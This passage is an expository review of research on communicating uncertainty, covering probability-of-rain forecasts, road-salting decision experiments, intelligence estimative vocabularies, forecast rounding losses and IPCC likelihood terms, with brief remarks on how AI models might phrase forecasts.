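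*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies, describes several surveys in which many or most people could not pick out the official meaning of a chance of rain. It also cites a 2018 study in which the vast majority answered correctly when the right answer referred to the share of computer simulations that predicted rain. An older study in the review concluded that people understand "30% chance" well enough but are unsure which event it refers to. The remedy is to define the event more clearly. A forecast of "rain" without a number would leave the same doubt about where and when it will rain.

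### How well the numbers match the weather

The first probability forecasts varied in reliability. Diemer reports on 16 western stations that compared their forecast chances of rain with how often it rained in early 1966. Nine achieved good reliability, five needed more training, and two sent in too little data. Forecasters did better with low probabilities than with high ones, which they tended to overstate.

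Practice and regular scoring seem to have helped. Wilks describes the calibration of the national forecasts as excellent over many years and concludes that users can take the numbers at face value. His evidence includes about 12,000 forecasts from half of 1980, enough to estimate how often it rained after a given forecast probability with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

### Salting the roads

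Even when probabilities are well calibrated, people may not use them well. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues tested this in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006) with 51 students, who each ran an imaginary road maintenance company for three games of 30 nights. Salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. If the temperature fell below freezing on unsalted roads, the student lost between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. The chance of freezing that justified salting therefore ranged from 10% to 50%. Students received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left from one randomly chosen game.

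Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. One group also knew that the forecasts were wrong by about 2°F on average. A second group saw the expected error for each night, and a third saw both that error and the probability of frost. The first group effectively had a blanket hedge, though a more useful one than "forecasts are uncertain", while the other two had targeted hedges.

When the forecast is 34°F, the chance of frost is about 2% if the expected error is 1°F and 31% if it is 4°F. A student who knew only the average error would estimate 16% in both cases. On a Monday, when the threshold for salting was 12.5%, she would salt both times, wasting her money when the chance was only 2%.

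Roulston and colleagues judged each decision by its expected profit, given the true chance of frost, so that lucky guesses would not count as skill. By this measure, students who saw the nightly error made 10% to 12% more than those who saw only the average error, and the variance of their profits, a measure of risk, was about 30% lower. Adding the probability of frost to the nightly error made no significant difference. The students' actual earnings were almost the same in all three groups, because luck outweighed the advantage over 90 nights. The benefit was also limited to a few nights, since someone who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have matched an ideal player's choice on all but 11 of the 90.

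Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published a larger experiment of this kind in 2012, and LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) gives the full results. On each of 120 nights, 304 students chose between paying $1,000 of play money for salt and risking a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost exceeded 17%. Some students saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw either the percentage chance of frost, the same chance as a number of days out of 100, or a computer's advice on whether to salt. The advice applied the 17% threshold exactly, so a student who always followed it would have made the best possible decisions. For half of the nights, the experimenters doubled the spread of the forecast errors.

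The table gives results for the 150 students in the analysis who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Each cost is the average amount per night, in play dollars, above an ideal player's costs.

| What students saw with the temperature | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 140 | 521 | 2.14 |
| Advice | 127 | 459 | 2.21 |
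| Chance of frost, as a percentage | 91 | 355 | 2.58 |
| Chance of frost, as days out of 100 | 89 | 320 | 2.82 |

Both versions of the probability led to significantly better decisions and higher trust than the plain forecast, while the advice did not. Larger errors reduced trust in every group, but their effect on decisions depended on whether students had a probability. LeClerc compared nights with the same forecast temperature on which salting was the right choice in both halves of the game. Students with a probability salted on 64% of these nights when the forecasts were accurate and 72% when the errors were larger. Among students without one, the share fell from 63% to 58%. Larger errors made frost more likely on those nights, but students without a probability couldn't see that risk rise. They saw only that the forecasts were often wrong, and took more risks.

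The probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust among students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first. When these students later saw the accurate forecasts, they gave them an average trust rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who had seen the accurate forecasts first.

The percentage also seems to have encouraged some students to gamble. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. A chance of one in five may have looked small. When asked about their strategy, only two of the 155 students given a probability described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

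Salting every night would have cost only 76 more than ideal play with the accurate forecasts and no more with the inaccurate ones, so every group would have done better on average by ignoring the forecasts. The experiment shows that students decide better with a probability than with a temperature alone, but not that they decide well.

### After a false alarm

Students who received advice had reason to distrust it, because on the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salt 42 times but frost followed only 17 times. The advice was still good, since failing to salt before a frost cost six times as much as salting, but on average students followed it for only three nights before giving up. In a second experiment, explaining the reasoning behind the advice did not significantly improve students' trust or the expected cost of their decisions.

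LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested two remedies. One was to give fewer warnings, by raising the chance of frost at which the computer recommended salt, and the other was to show the chance of frost beside the advice. LeClerc's dissertation gives the figures, which come from 354 students playing for 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%.

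| Computer advised salt when the chance of frost was at least | Advice to salt that was a false alarm | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1,084 | 1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 1,050 | 991 |
| 30% | 60% | 1,033 | 994 |
| 40% | 53% | 1,042 | 997 |

Raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on costs, trust or how closely students followed the advice. Adding the probability to the 20% advice cut the cost by 59 a night, nearly half of the gap between students who saw that advice alone and an ideal player, who would have paid 920. Students also followed the advice more closely, and their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though the rise in trust could be due to chance. Three of the four groups that saw the probability beside the advice did slightly better than they would have by salting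 every night at a cost of 1,000, while none of the groups with advice alone did.

Including the chance of frost probably helps here because it changes what the student counts as a mistake. If the computer only recommends salt and the night stays warm, the advice looks wrong. If it also gives a 25% chance of frost, the student knows to expect a warm night three times out of four.

All these participants were students playing a game, and the probabilities they saw were calibrated by design, but wider research has found similar results. Ripberger and colleagues found that in nearly all the studies that compared the two, people given a probability made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better than people given a forecast without one. They make an exception for broad statements such as "it is impossible to ever know for sure what will happen", which can undermine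 trust. The journal version of their review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds that the benefits depend on the forecaster presenting the probability well.

Several studies in the review also found that most people assume a forecast is uncertain even when it gives only a single number. LeClerc's students did too, so a blanket hedge would have added nothing to what they already knew. Among those who saw only a temperature and described a cut-off for salting, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing.

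### Why the rule worked for weather

The Weather Bureau's rule required a number that changed from day to day, and the Bureau checked that number against the rain gauge. Its users could check it too. Early in the programme, Epstein himself was wary of the new forecasts. Wilks recounts that he thought a stated 50% might reflect a true chance anywhere from 20% to 80%. Epstein also gave a formula for how a user should revise that view as results come in:

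revised chance = (L × stated chance + rainy days) ÷ (L + number of forecasts)

L measures the user's initial confidence in the forecasts, as if she had already seen L forecasts whose outcomes matched the stated chance. Epstein's own value was about 10. If rain followed 63 of the next 90 forecasts of 50%, he would read the next 50% forecast as 68%. People can learn this way from weather forecasts because they see many of them and usually learn the outcome within days. *Communicating forecast uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a US survey in which people saw weather forecasts an average of 115 times a month. Someone who asks an AI model a single question has no such record and may wait months for the outcome.

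Weather forecasts also reach people who act at very different probabilities. In Roulston and colleagues' game, the same 30% chance of frost justified salting the roads on a Wednesday but not on a Saturday. Wilks credits the meteorologist Irving Gringorten with arguing in 1950 that probabilities let forecasters leave such choices to the people who bear the costs.

### Overstating the chance of rain

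Forecasters sometimes decide for the user how cautious to be. LeClerc notes that they tend to forecast bad weather too often, because people usually regard a missed event as worse than a false alarm. Commercial forecasters have a similar incentive, since a customer caught in unexpected rain is more likely to complain than one who carried an umbrella unnecessarily. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time.

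As with shrunk numbers, a user who knew that the forecaster inflated a 5% chance of rain to 20% could correct for it, unless the forecaster also said 20% when the chance really was 20%. A rule requiring a probability on every forecast would allow either number, so enforcing calibration also requires checking the forecasts against the rainfall record.

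## Intelligence estimates: vague words and the information they lose

Intelligence agencies have mostly expressed uncertainty in words, whereas weather forecasters use percentages. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

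Kent then asked the other board members the same question. They had all agreed to the same sentence, but Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the lowest odds anyone gave were about 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he began to wonder whether its members had spent months agreeing only on wording. The vague phrase had misled readers and hidden a disagreement that the forecasters could have argued about.

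A similar phrase misled President Kennedy ten years later, before the Bay of Pigs invasion. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the invasion's chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to Kennedy called it "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

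### Kent's scale and its opponents

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix what the words meant. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. Their second version started from the odds and had five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
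- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they wanted analysts to stop modifying it with words like "serious" or "distinct". Kent hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but he added that it might not if analysts had already dulled their readers by using the word for unimportant events. Requiring AI models to hedge every forecast could likewise lead readers to ignore the hedges that matter.

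Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because these could hint at a likelihood when the evidence was too thin for "probably". Kent thought such phrases let writers suggest odds without taking responsibility for a judgment. But he conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that those readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though a few offices pasted his chart on their walls.

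### The current US standard

The US government now has the official vocabulary that Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven bands and assigns terms to each. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

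The directive requires analysts to express uncertainty about every major judgment by giving its likelihood, explaining where the uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, listing developments that would change it. A fixed disclaimer would not meet this requirement. Analysts also must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

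Agencies do not always follow the scale. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. The report listed the official likelihood terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in the judgment that President Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could see that the agencies differed, but not how likely each agency thought the judgment was to be true.

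In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he has written and edited used the official framework. He thinks its seven probability bands are too many and proposes four. His figure is one person's recollection, but it suggests that an organization can adopt a detailed rule about uncertainty and its analysts will still write mostly "likely" and "unlikely".

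### How people interpret the words

Wark surveyed how intelligence staff understood such phrases in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay. In his survey, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers chose a percentage for each phrase. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%, but "possibly" and "serious possibility" did not. For "serious possibility", only about half of the analysts were within 10 points of the most common answer, and the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%.

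In a smaller 2015 survey, 123 members of the public made similar judgments. The table shows the results, as reported by Sileo and Moens (2022) in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, next to the official US definitions.

| Phrase | Median answer | Spread around the median | Official US meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | ±10.9 points | 95–99% |
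| Likely | 70% | ±11.3 | 55–80% |
| Probable | 70% | ±14.7 | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20% | ±15.0 | 20–45% |
| Improbable | 10% | ±17.5 | 20–45% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | ±17.0 | 1–5% |

People agree fairly well about what "likely" means, and their median estimate falls within the official range. They agree less about words for low chances, which matter most to readers who should take precautions even when the risk is small. ODNI treats "improbable" as a synonym for "unlikely", but the typical respondent thought it meant half the chance that "unlikely" does. Suppose an analyst writes "improbable" for an event with a 30% chance, as the standard allows. A reader who should act on any chance above 15% will do nothing if she takes the word to mean 10%.

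Kent warned in a footnote that describing a 30% chance as "improbable" would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. One remedy is to base the definitions on ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood such vocabularies better than the official ones. Language models add another source of mismatch. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested 17 phrases and found that GPT-4's probabilities differed significantly from people's for 12 of them.

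### What rounding costs

Even if every reader knew the official definitions, words would still lose information because each word covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified the original superforecasters. In these data, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

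The researchers calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell into, and calculated the score again. With three equal bands, for instance, everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They then took the percentage change in the score on each question and averaged across questions, so that a question with many forecasts counted no more than one with few.

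They tested four sets of bands, each based on a way analysts express uncertainty. Two sets had seven bands. One came from Directive 203 and the other from the National Intelligence Council's guidelines, which divided the scale equally. The third set had three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence. The fourth had two bands, for phrases like "we assess" and "we judge", which indicate only that the analyst thinks something is probably true. The 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons used "we assess" this way to state that Baghdad had resumed making chemical weapons.

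The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Directive 203 | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

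The superforecasters lost by far the most. Their averages exaggerate the loss, presumably because they were nearly certain and right on some questions, so their scores started close to zero and any change was a large percentage. But the median losses show the same pattern. Superforecasters' median losses were 1.7% with the Directive 203 bands, 10.2% with seven equal bands, 54.7% with three and 141.7% with two.

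Coarse categories reduce accuracy most for forecasters who can justify probabilities near 0% or 100%. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event 98%, her expected Brier score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.020. Rounding to 83.3% adds the square of the 14.7-point change, which more than doubles the score to 0.041. If she gives 70%, the same rounding raises her expected score from 0.21 to 0.228, or about 8%. Directive 203 avoids most of this loss because its top and bottom bands are narrow, so 98% becomes 97%.

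The low figures in the Directive 203 column are the best argument for using words. Using seven well-placed terms reduces the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%, provided that readers know the bands. The rounding test leaves out the additional error that occurs when a reader misunderstands the word, as Kennedy did. The former analyst's proposed four bands would probably reduce accuracy more than the current seven, although nobody seems to have tested them.

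A particular user can also lose a lot from vague wording even when the average score changes little. "Unlikely" covers both 22% and 43%, so someone who should act above 30% can't tell from the word whether to act. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, which includes the 12.5% threshold for gritting winter roads. In comments to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains in accuracy from finer distinctions were especially large for very rare events.

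Rounding improved some forecasts. Friedman and colleagues found that, for forecasts in the top and bottom seventh of the scale, rounding to equal bands improved the whole group's median score by 0.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were overconfident at the extremes, and rounding moved a 99% forecast down to about 93%. But the average score for the same forecasts got worse, and superforecasters' extreme forecasts got worse by both measures.

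Education and skill with numbers had little to do with the ability to make fine distinctions once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting accuracy. About an hour of training in probability, working in a group, and answering more questions were all associated with finer distinctions, though answering more questions may only have made small losses easier to detect. Still, the results give little support for excusing "poets" from using numbers.

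The test did not compare people who wrote in words with people who wrote in percentages, because everyone in the tournament gave numbers. The average forecast was also made only 76 days before its question closed, and analysts may not be able to draw such fine distinctions about events several years away. Still, the pattern across groups is a problem for a hedging rule that pushes AI models toward a few vague phrases. The best AI systems now match superforecasters' accuracy on some benchmarks, and if they make equally fine distinctions, such a rule would remove more information from their forecasts than from a weak forecaster's.

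### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Analysts can also lose information by choosing numbers too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a number on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. These numbers appeared only in internal drafts, and readers of the finished reports saw phrases such as "very unlikely".

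The forecasts were very good. The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the overall Brier score was 0.074. In Murphy's decomposition, uncertainty was 0.240, resolution 0.182 and reliability 0.016, so the analysts separated events from non-events well. Their calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

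The analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that they were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. This is plausible, since people usually show the opposite pattern and become more overconfident on hard questions, but the study did not test it.

Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts by raising the odds to a fixed power, using the same kind of formula that improved the AIA Forecaster. The best power was 2.2, which changes 75% to 92% and 90% to 99%. The typical gap between the stated chances and the observed frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The correction leaves resolution unchanged and would improve the Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060.

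They also devised a version that analysts could use without new numbers. It moves each forecast to the nearest point on the existing scale, so a 7.5 out of 10 becomes a 9, and a 9 becomes a 10. This worked almost as well, with a typical gap of 4.6 points. But it turns "almost certain" into "certain", which could mislead a reader who needs to prepare for a 1% or 2% chance of being wrong.

Mandel and Barnes chose the power and measured the improvement on the same forecasts, and they advise other agencies to study their own forecasting records before using the same power. They also note that regular readers may already have learned to treat these analysts' forecasts as too cautious. If the agency corrected the numbers without telling those readers, they would correct the numbers again and become overconfident.

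The correction was possible only because the analysts had written down numbers. Another 16% of their forecasts used words like "could" and "might", which were too vague to translate into numbers, so nobody can tell whether those forecasts were too cautious or too bold. When Mandel and Barnes treated them as 50% forecasts in a separate check, the overall Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097.

### Officials who were too confident

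The Canadian result suggests too much caution, but *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among national security officials. It analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, and 96% of them would have scored better by making every judgment less certain.

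For these officials, a uniform shift toward caution would have helped. Moving every probability halfway to 50% turns 90% into 70%, much closer to the actual 57%, and turns 10% into 30%, close to the actual 32%. The same shift would lower a Canadian forecast of 75% to about 63%, though such events happened roughly nine times in ten.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how people produced the judgments. The officials Friedman surveyed answered quick questions, mostly about present facts, while the Canadian analysts researched their own subjects and managers reviewed their work. The officials were even more overconfident about the forecasts Friedman collected, although those questions may have been harder.

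Friedman gave some officials a two-minute briefing explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident and would have scored better with less certainty. The briefed officials had an average score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those without the briefing (lower is better). A general instruction to be more cautious therefore helped a group with a measured record of overconfidence, but the group would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

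### Do numbers suggest too much precision?

In the tournament, the difference between a 60% and a 70% forecast contained information, though not much for the typical forecaster. Rounding forecasts between 57% and 71% to their midpoint made them 2.3% less accurate on average, and 7.0% less accurate for superforecasters. Many analysts object that a figure like 70% implies knowledge nobody has about world politics. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asks in a leading textbook on intelligence what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from "greater conviction". If the difference were only a gut feeling, as he suggests, rounding would not have made the forecasts less accurate.

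Critics also worry that numbers make decision-makers bolder, because a percentage looks scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments that tested this with national security professionals. Contrary to the critics' prediction, those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. However, officials may behave differently when a real operation is at stake.

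In the 2017 experiments, giving percentages did make professionals more overconfident in their own estimates, especially the least accurate among them. But words don't reliably prevent overconfidence. In Friedman's later study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. People in the 2017 experiments who only read numerical estimates became more careful. Someone who asks an AI model for a forecast is also a reader, and if the model gives numbers, its developer can check them against outcomes for overconfidence.

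## Climate assessments: defined words and how readers take them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, defines its probability words much as US intelligence agencies do and prints the definitions in its reports. Psychologists have tested how thousands of readers interpret those words.

### Two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains the panel's current rule. It defines seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). "Likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%, so the ranges overlap. Authors who think an event has a 95% chance can correctly call it "likely", and a reader can't tell whether they chose the weaker word out of caution or because they thought the chance was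 70%. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55–80%.

A second scale, from "very low" to "very high", expresses confidence in a finding. Authors base the level on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how much agreement it leads to. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to treat confidence as a probability. Authors should generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so most findings carry either a confidence level or a likelihood.

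As in the US intelligence standard, the separate scale lets authors distinguish a well-founded estimate of 50% from a guess. Under the guidance, they should not use "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to express a lack of knowledge.

Authors who know only the direction of a change give a level of confidence. Those who can estimate a range also say how likely the true value is to fall inside it, and those who have a full probability distribution present it. When the evidence allows, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range such as 90–95% to any of the seven terms. They also let authors state findings as facts, without qualifiers, when the evidence is overwhelming. The panel therefore does not require authors to hedge every statement, even though critics often accuse it of overconfidence or alarm.

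Authors have favoured the confidence scale. *Confident, likely, or both*, which analyses three of the panel's later special reports, finds that the use of confidence terms kept growing, as it had in earlier reports. It also describes complaints that authors apply the rule inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Readers cannot compare a confidence level with a probability threshold for action. For example, a town that should build a sea wall if the chance of a flood exceeds 10% learns little from "medium confidence" that floods will become more common.

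### What readers took the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

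The table compares the median estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two.

| Term | Panel's definition | Median estimate, word only | Median estimate, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a number in the sentence, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean the same as "unlikely". The table of definitions helped only a little, and 52% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%. Putting numbers beside the words cut the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. Even then, the typical estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%. Someone with a threshold of 12.5%, such as the road gritter, would therefore act on a risk that the panel puts below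 10%.

Some of this drift toward 50% may come from how the sentences were worded. To balance the probability words, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the panel's "likely" statements with "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Three of the six sentences with low-probability words contain a double negative, such as one saying that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. The researchers averaged each person's answers for a term, so someone who answered 5% twice, then lost track of the negatives and answered 90%, would have averaged 33%. In the survey of 123 members of the public, which used no such sentences, the median for "unlikely" was 20%.

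However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives are probably not the main cause. The "very likely" sentences had no double negatives, yet a quarter of participants still took the term to mean less than 70%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, which Budescu published with three colleagues in 2014. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports. One group had the table of definitions, while the other always saw the numerical range beside the word. The same drift appeared in every sample, with people's estimates closer to 50% than the panel intended. On average, 27% of estimates matched the definitions in the group with the table, compared with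 40% in the group that saw the ranges. Showing the ranges also made the terms easier to tell apart and their interpretation more consistent across languages.

Putting numbers in the sentence helped far more than putting them in a table elsewhere in the report, but most estimates still fell outside the defined ranges. A glossary of a model's probability words, published by its developer, would probably help even less than the table, since few users would read it.

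Budescu also wants the panel to move its definitions closer to ordinary usage. In his study with Ho, about 40% of Australian and British answers matched ranges based on how Americans use the words, compared with 26% for the panel's own ranges. Some of that gain is to be expected, because the panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrow and close to the ends of the scale, so wider ranges would include more answers. But readers would also learn less from them about the forecasts that authors are surest of.

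Budescu's other proposal avoids this trade-off. Authors would print a range beside the word every time and narrow it when the evidence allowed, as in "likely (65%–75%)". The 2009 experiment suggests readers would notice the narrower ranges. When participants saw them beside the words, the typical gap between their own lowest and highest values for "likely" shrank from 32 points to 19.

Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one panel member who saw no problem, N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a 2014 summary for policymakers. He said that representatives of 195 countries had understood the current descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection". Another of the panel's authors, Shreekant Gupta, thought the panel should consider the study carefully. Ravindranath is right that the public is not the panel's only audience, or even its main one, but a lack of objections is weak evidence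 of understanding. Kent's colleagues did not object to "a serious possibility" either, although their readings of it ranged from 20% to 80%.

### What else changes a reader's number

The same word can also mean different things to the same person, depending on the event. For example, psychologists reported in the 1980s that people give a probability word a higher number when the event is common than when it is rare. Suppose a reader and a forecaster both take "likely" to mean 70%, but the reader simply averages that with what she already expected. If she expected 10%, she ends up at 40%. The more the forecast surprises her, the further her estimate ends up from the forecaster's 70%. If the forecaster had already allowed for the base rate (how common the event is) in reaching 70%, she has counted it twice. She has less room to do this if the forecast gives the number.

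Budescu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently and that their interpretations also depend on how bad the event would be. This may be because readers expect writers to use stronger words for worse outcomes, and discount those words accordingly. If the writer is instead following a fixed scale, these readers will underestimate the danger. Patt and Schrag suspected that this was happening with the panel's reports.

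Readers can also disagree about a forecast because the event is vague and they picture different things, as they do with the chance of rain. In the 2009 experiment, readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea-level change of 4 metres. The two events also differ in other ways, so vagueness may not explain the whole gap.

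A phrase can also direct attention toward an event or away from it. "There is a small chance of flooding" draws attention to the flood, while "flooding is unlikely" draws it to the likelihood that nothing will happen. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared such phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. The direction of a phrase hardly affected the probability people took it to mean. In one experiment, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%.

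The wording changed how people thought about the event. When they had to choose a reason to complete the forecast, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". People were also more likely to think a scientist disagreed with colleagues if the scientist called a temperature rise "unlikely" (48%) than if the scientist used the positive phrase (22%).

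In another experiment, 802 people read a projection about global warming of 3°C and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the projection called this warming "unlikely", 59 when it used the positive phrase "a small probability", and 62 when it gave only a "10–33% probability". The wording did not significantly affect how concerned people were. In a further experiment, it had little or no effect on perceived agreement when the projected change was larger than people had expected.

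The direction of a phrase can nonetheless affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people playing a computer game were less willing to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. Similarly, a grower who should cover her plants whenever the chance of frost is above 15% could leave them uncovered if a model called a 20% chance "unlikely". If a hedging rule accepts either phrase, the model's usual style determines which one she reads.

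### Ranges, open-ended warnings and trust

A forecaster might accept some loss of precision if admitting uncertainty made readers trust the forecast more. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested whether it does on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 US adults, in a study described in Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Everyone read that scientists expected the sea to rise by about 4 feet over the next century. Some also read that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and others that it could be anywhere from 1 to 7 feet. Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways.

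The full range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single estimate. When the passage about storm surges followed the range, the share was 4.9 points lower than with the single estimate, so adding the passage to the range lowered the share by about 13 points. Giesbrecht adds in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the passage made no difference when it followed the single estimate or the worst case alone.

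This is only indirect evidence against adding "no one can predict the future" to a forecast that already gives a range. The extra passage described surges of up to 20 feet suddenly flooding cities, so it was longer and more frightening than a stock disclaimer, and some readers may have reacted to the drama. The experiment also measured trust in scientists, not whether people made better decisions.

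van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested wording much closer to a stock disclaimer. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or a sentence stating that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Higher scores in the table mean more perceived uncertainty or more trust, and the trust scales run from 1 to 7.

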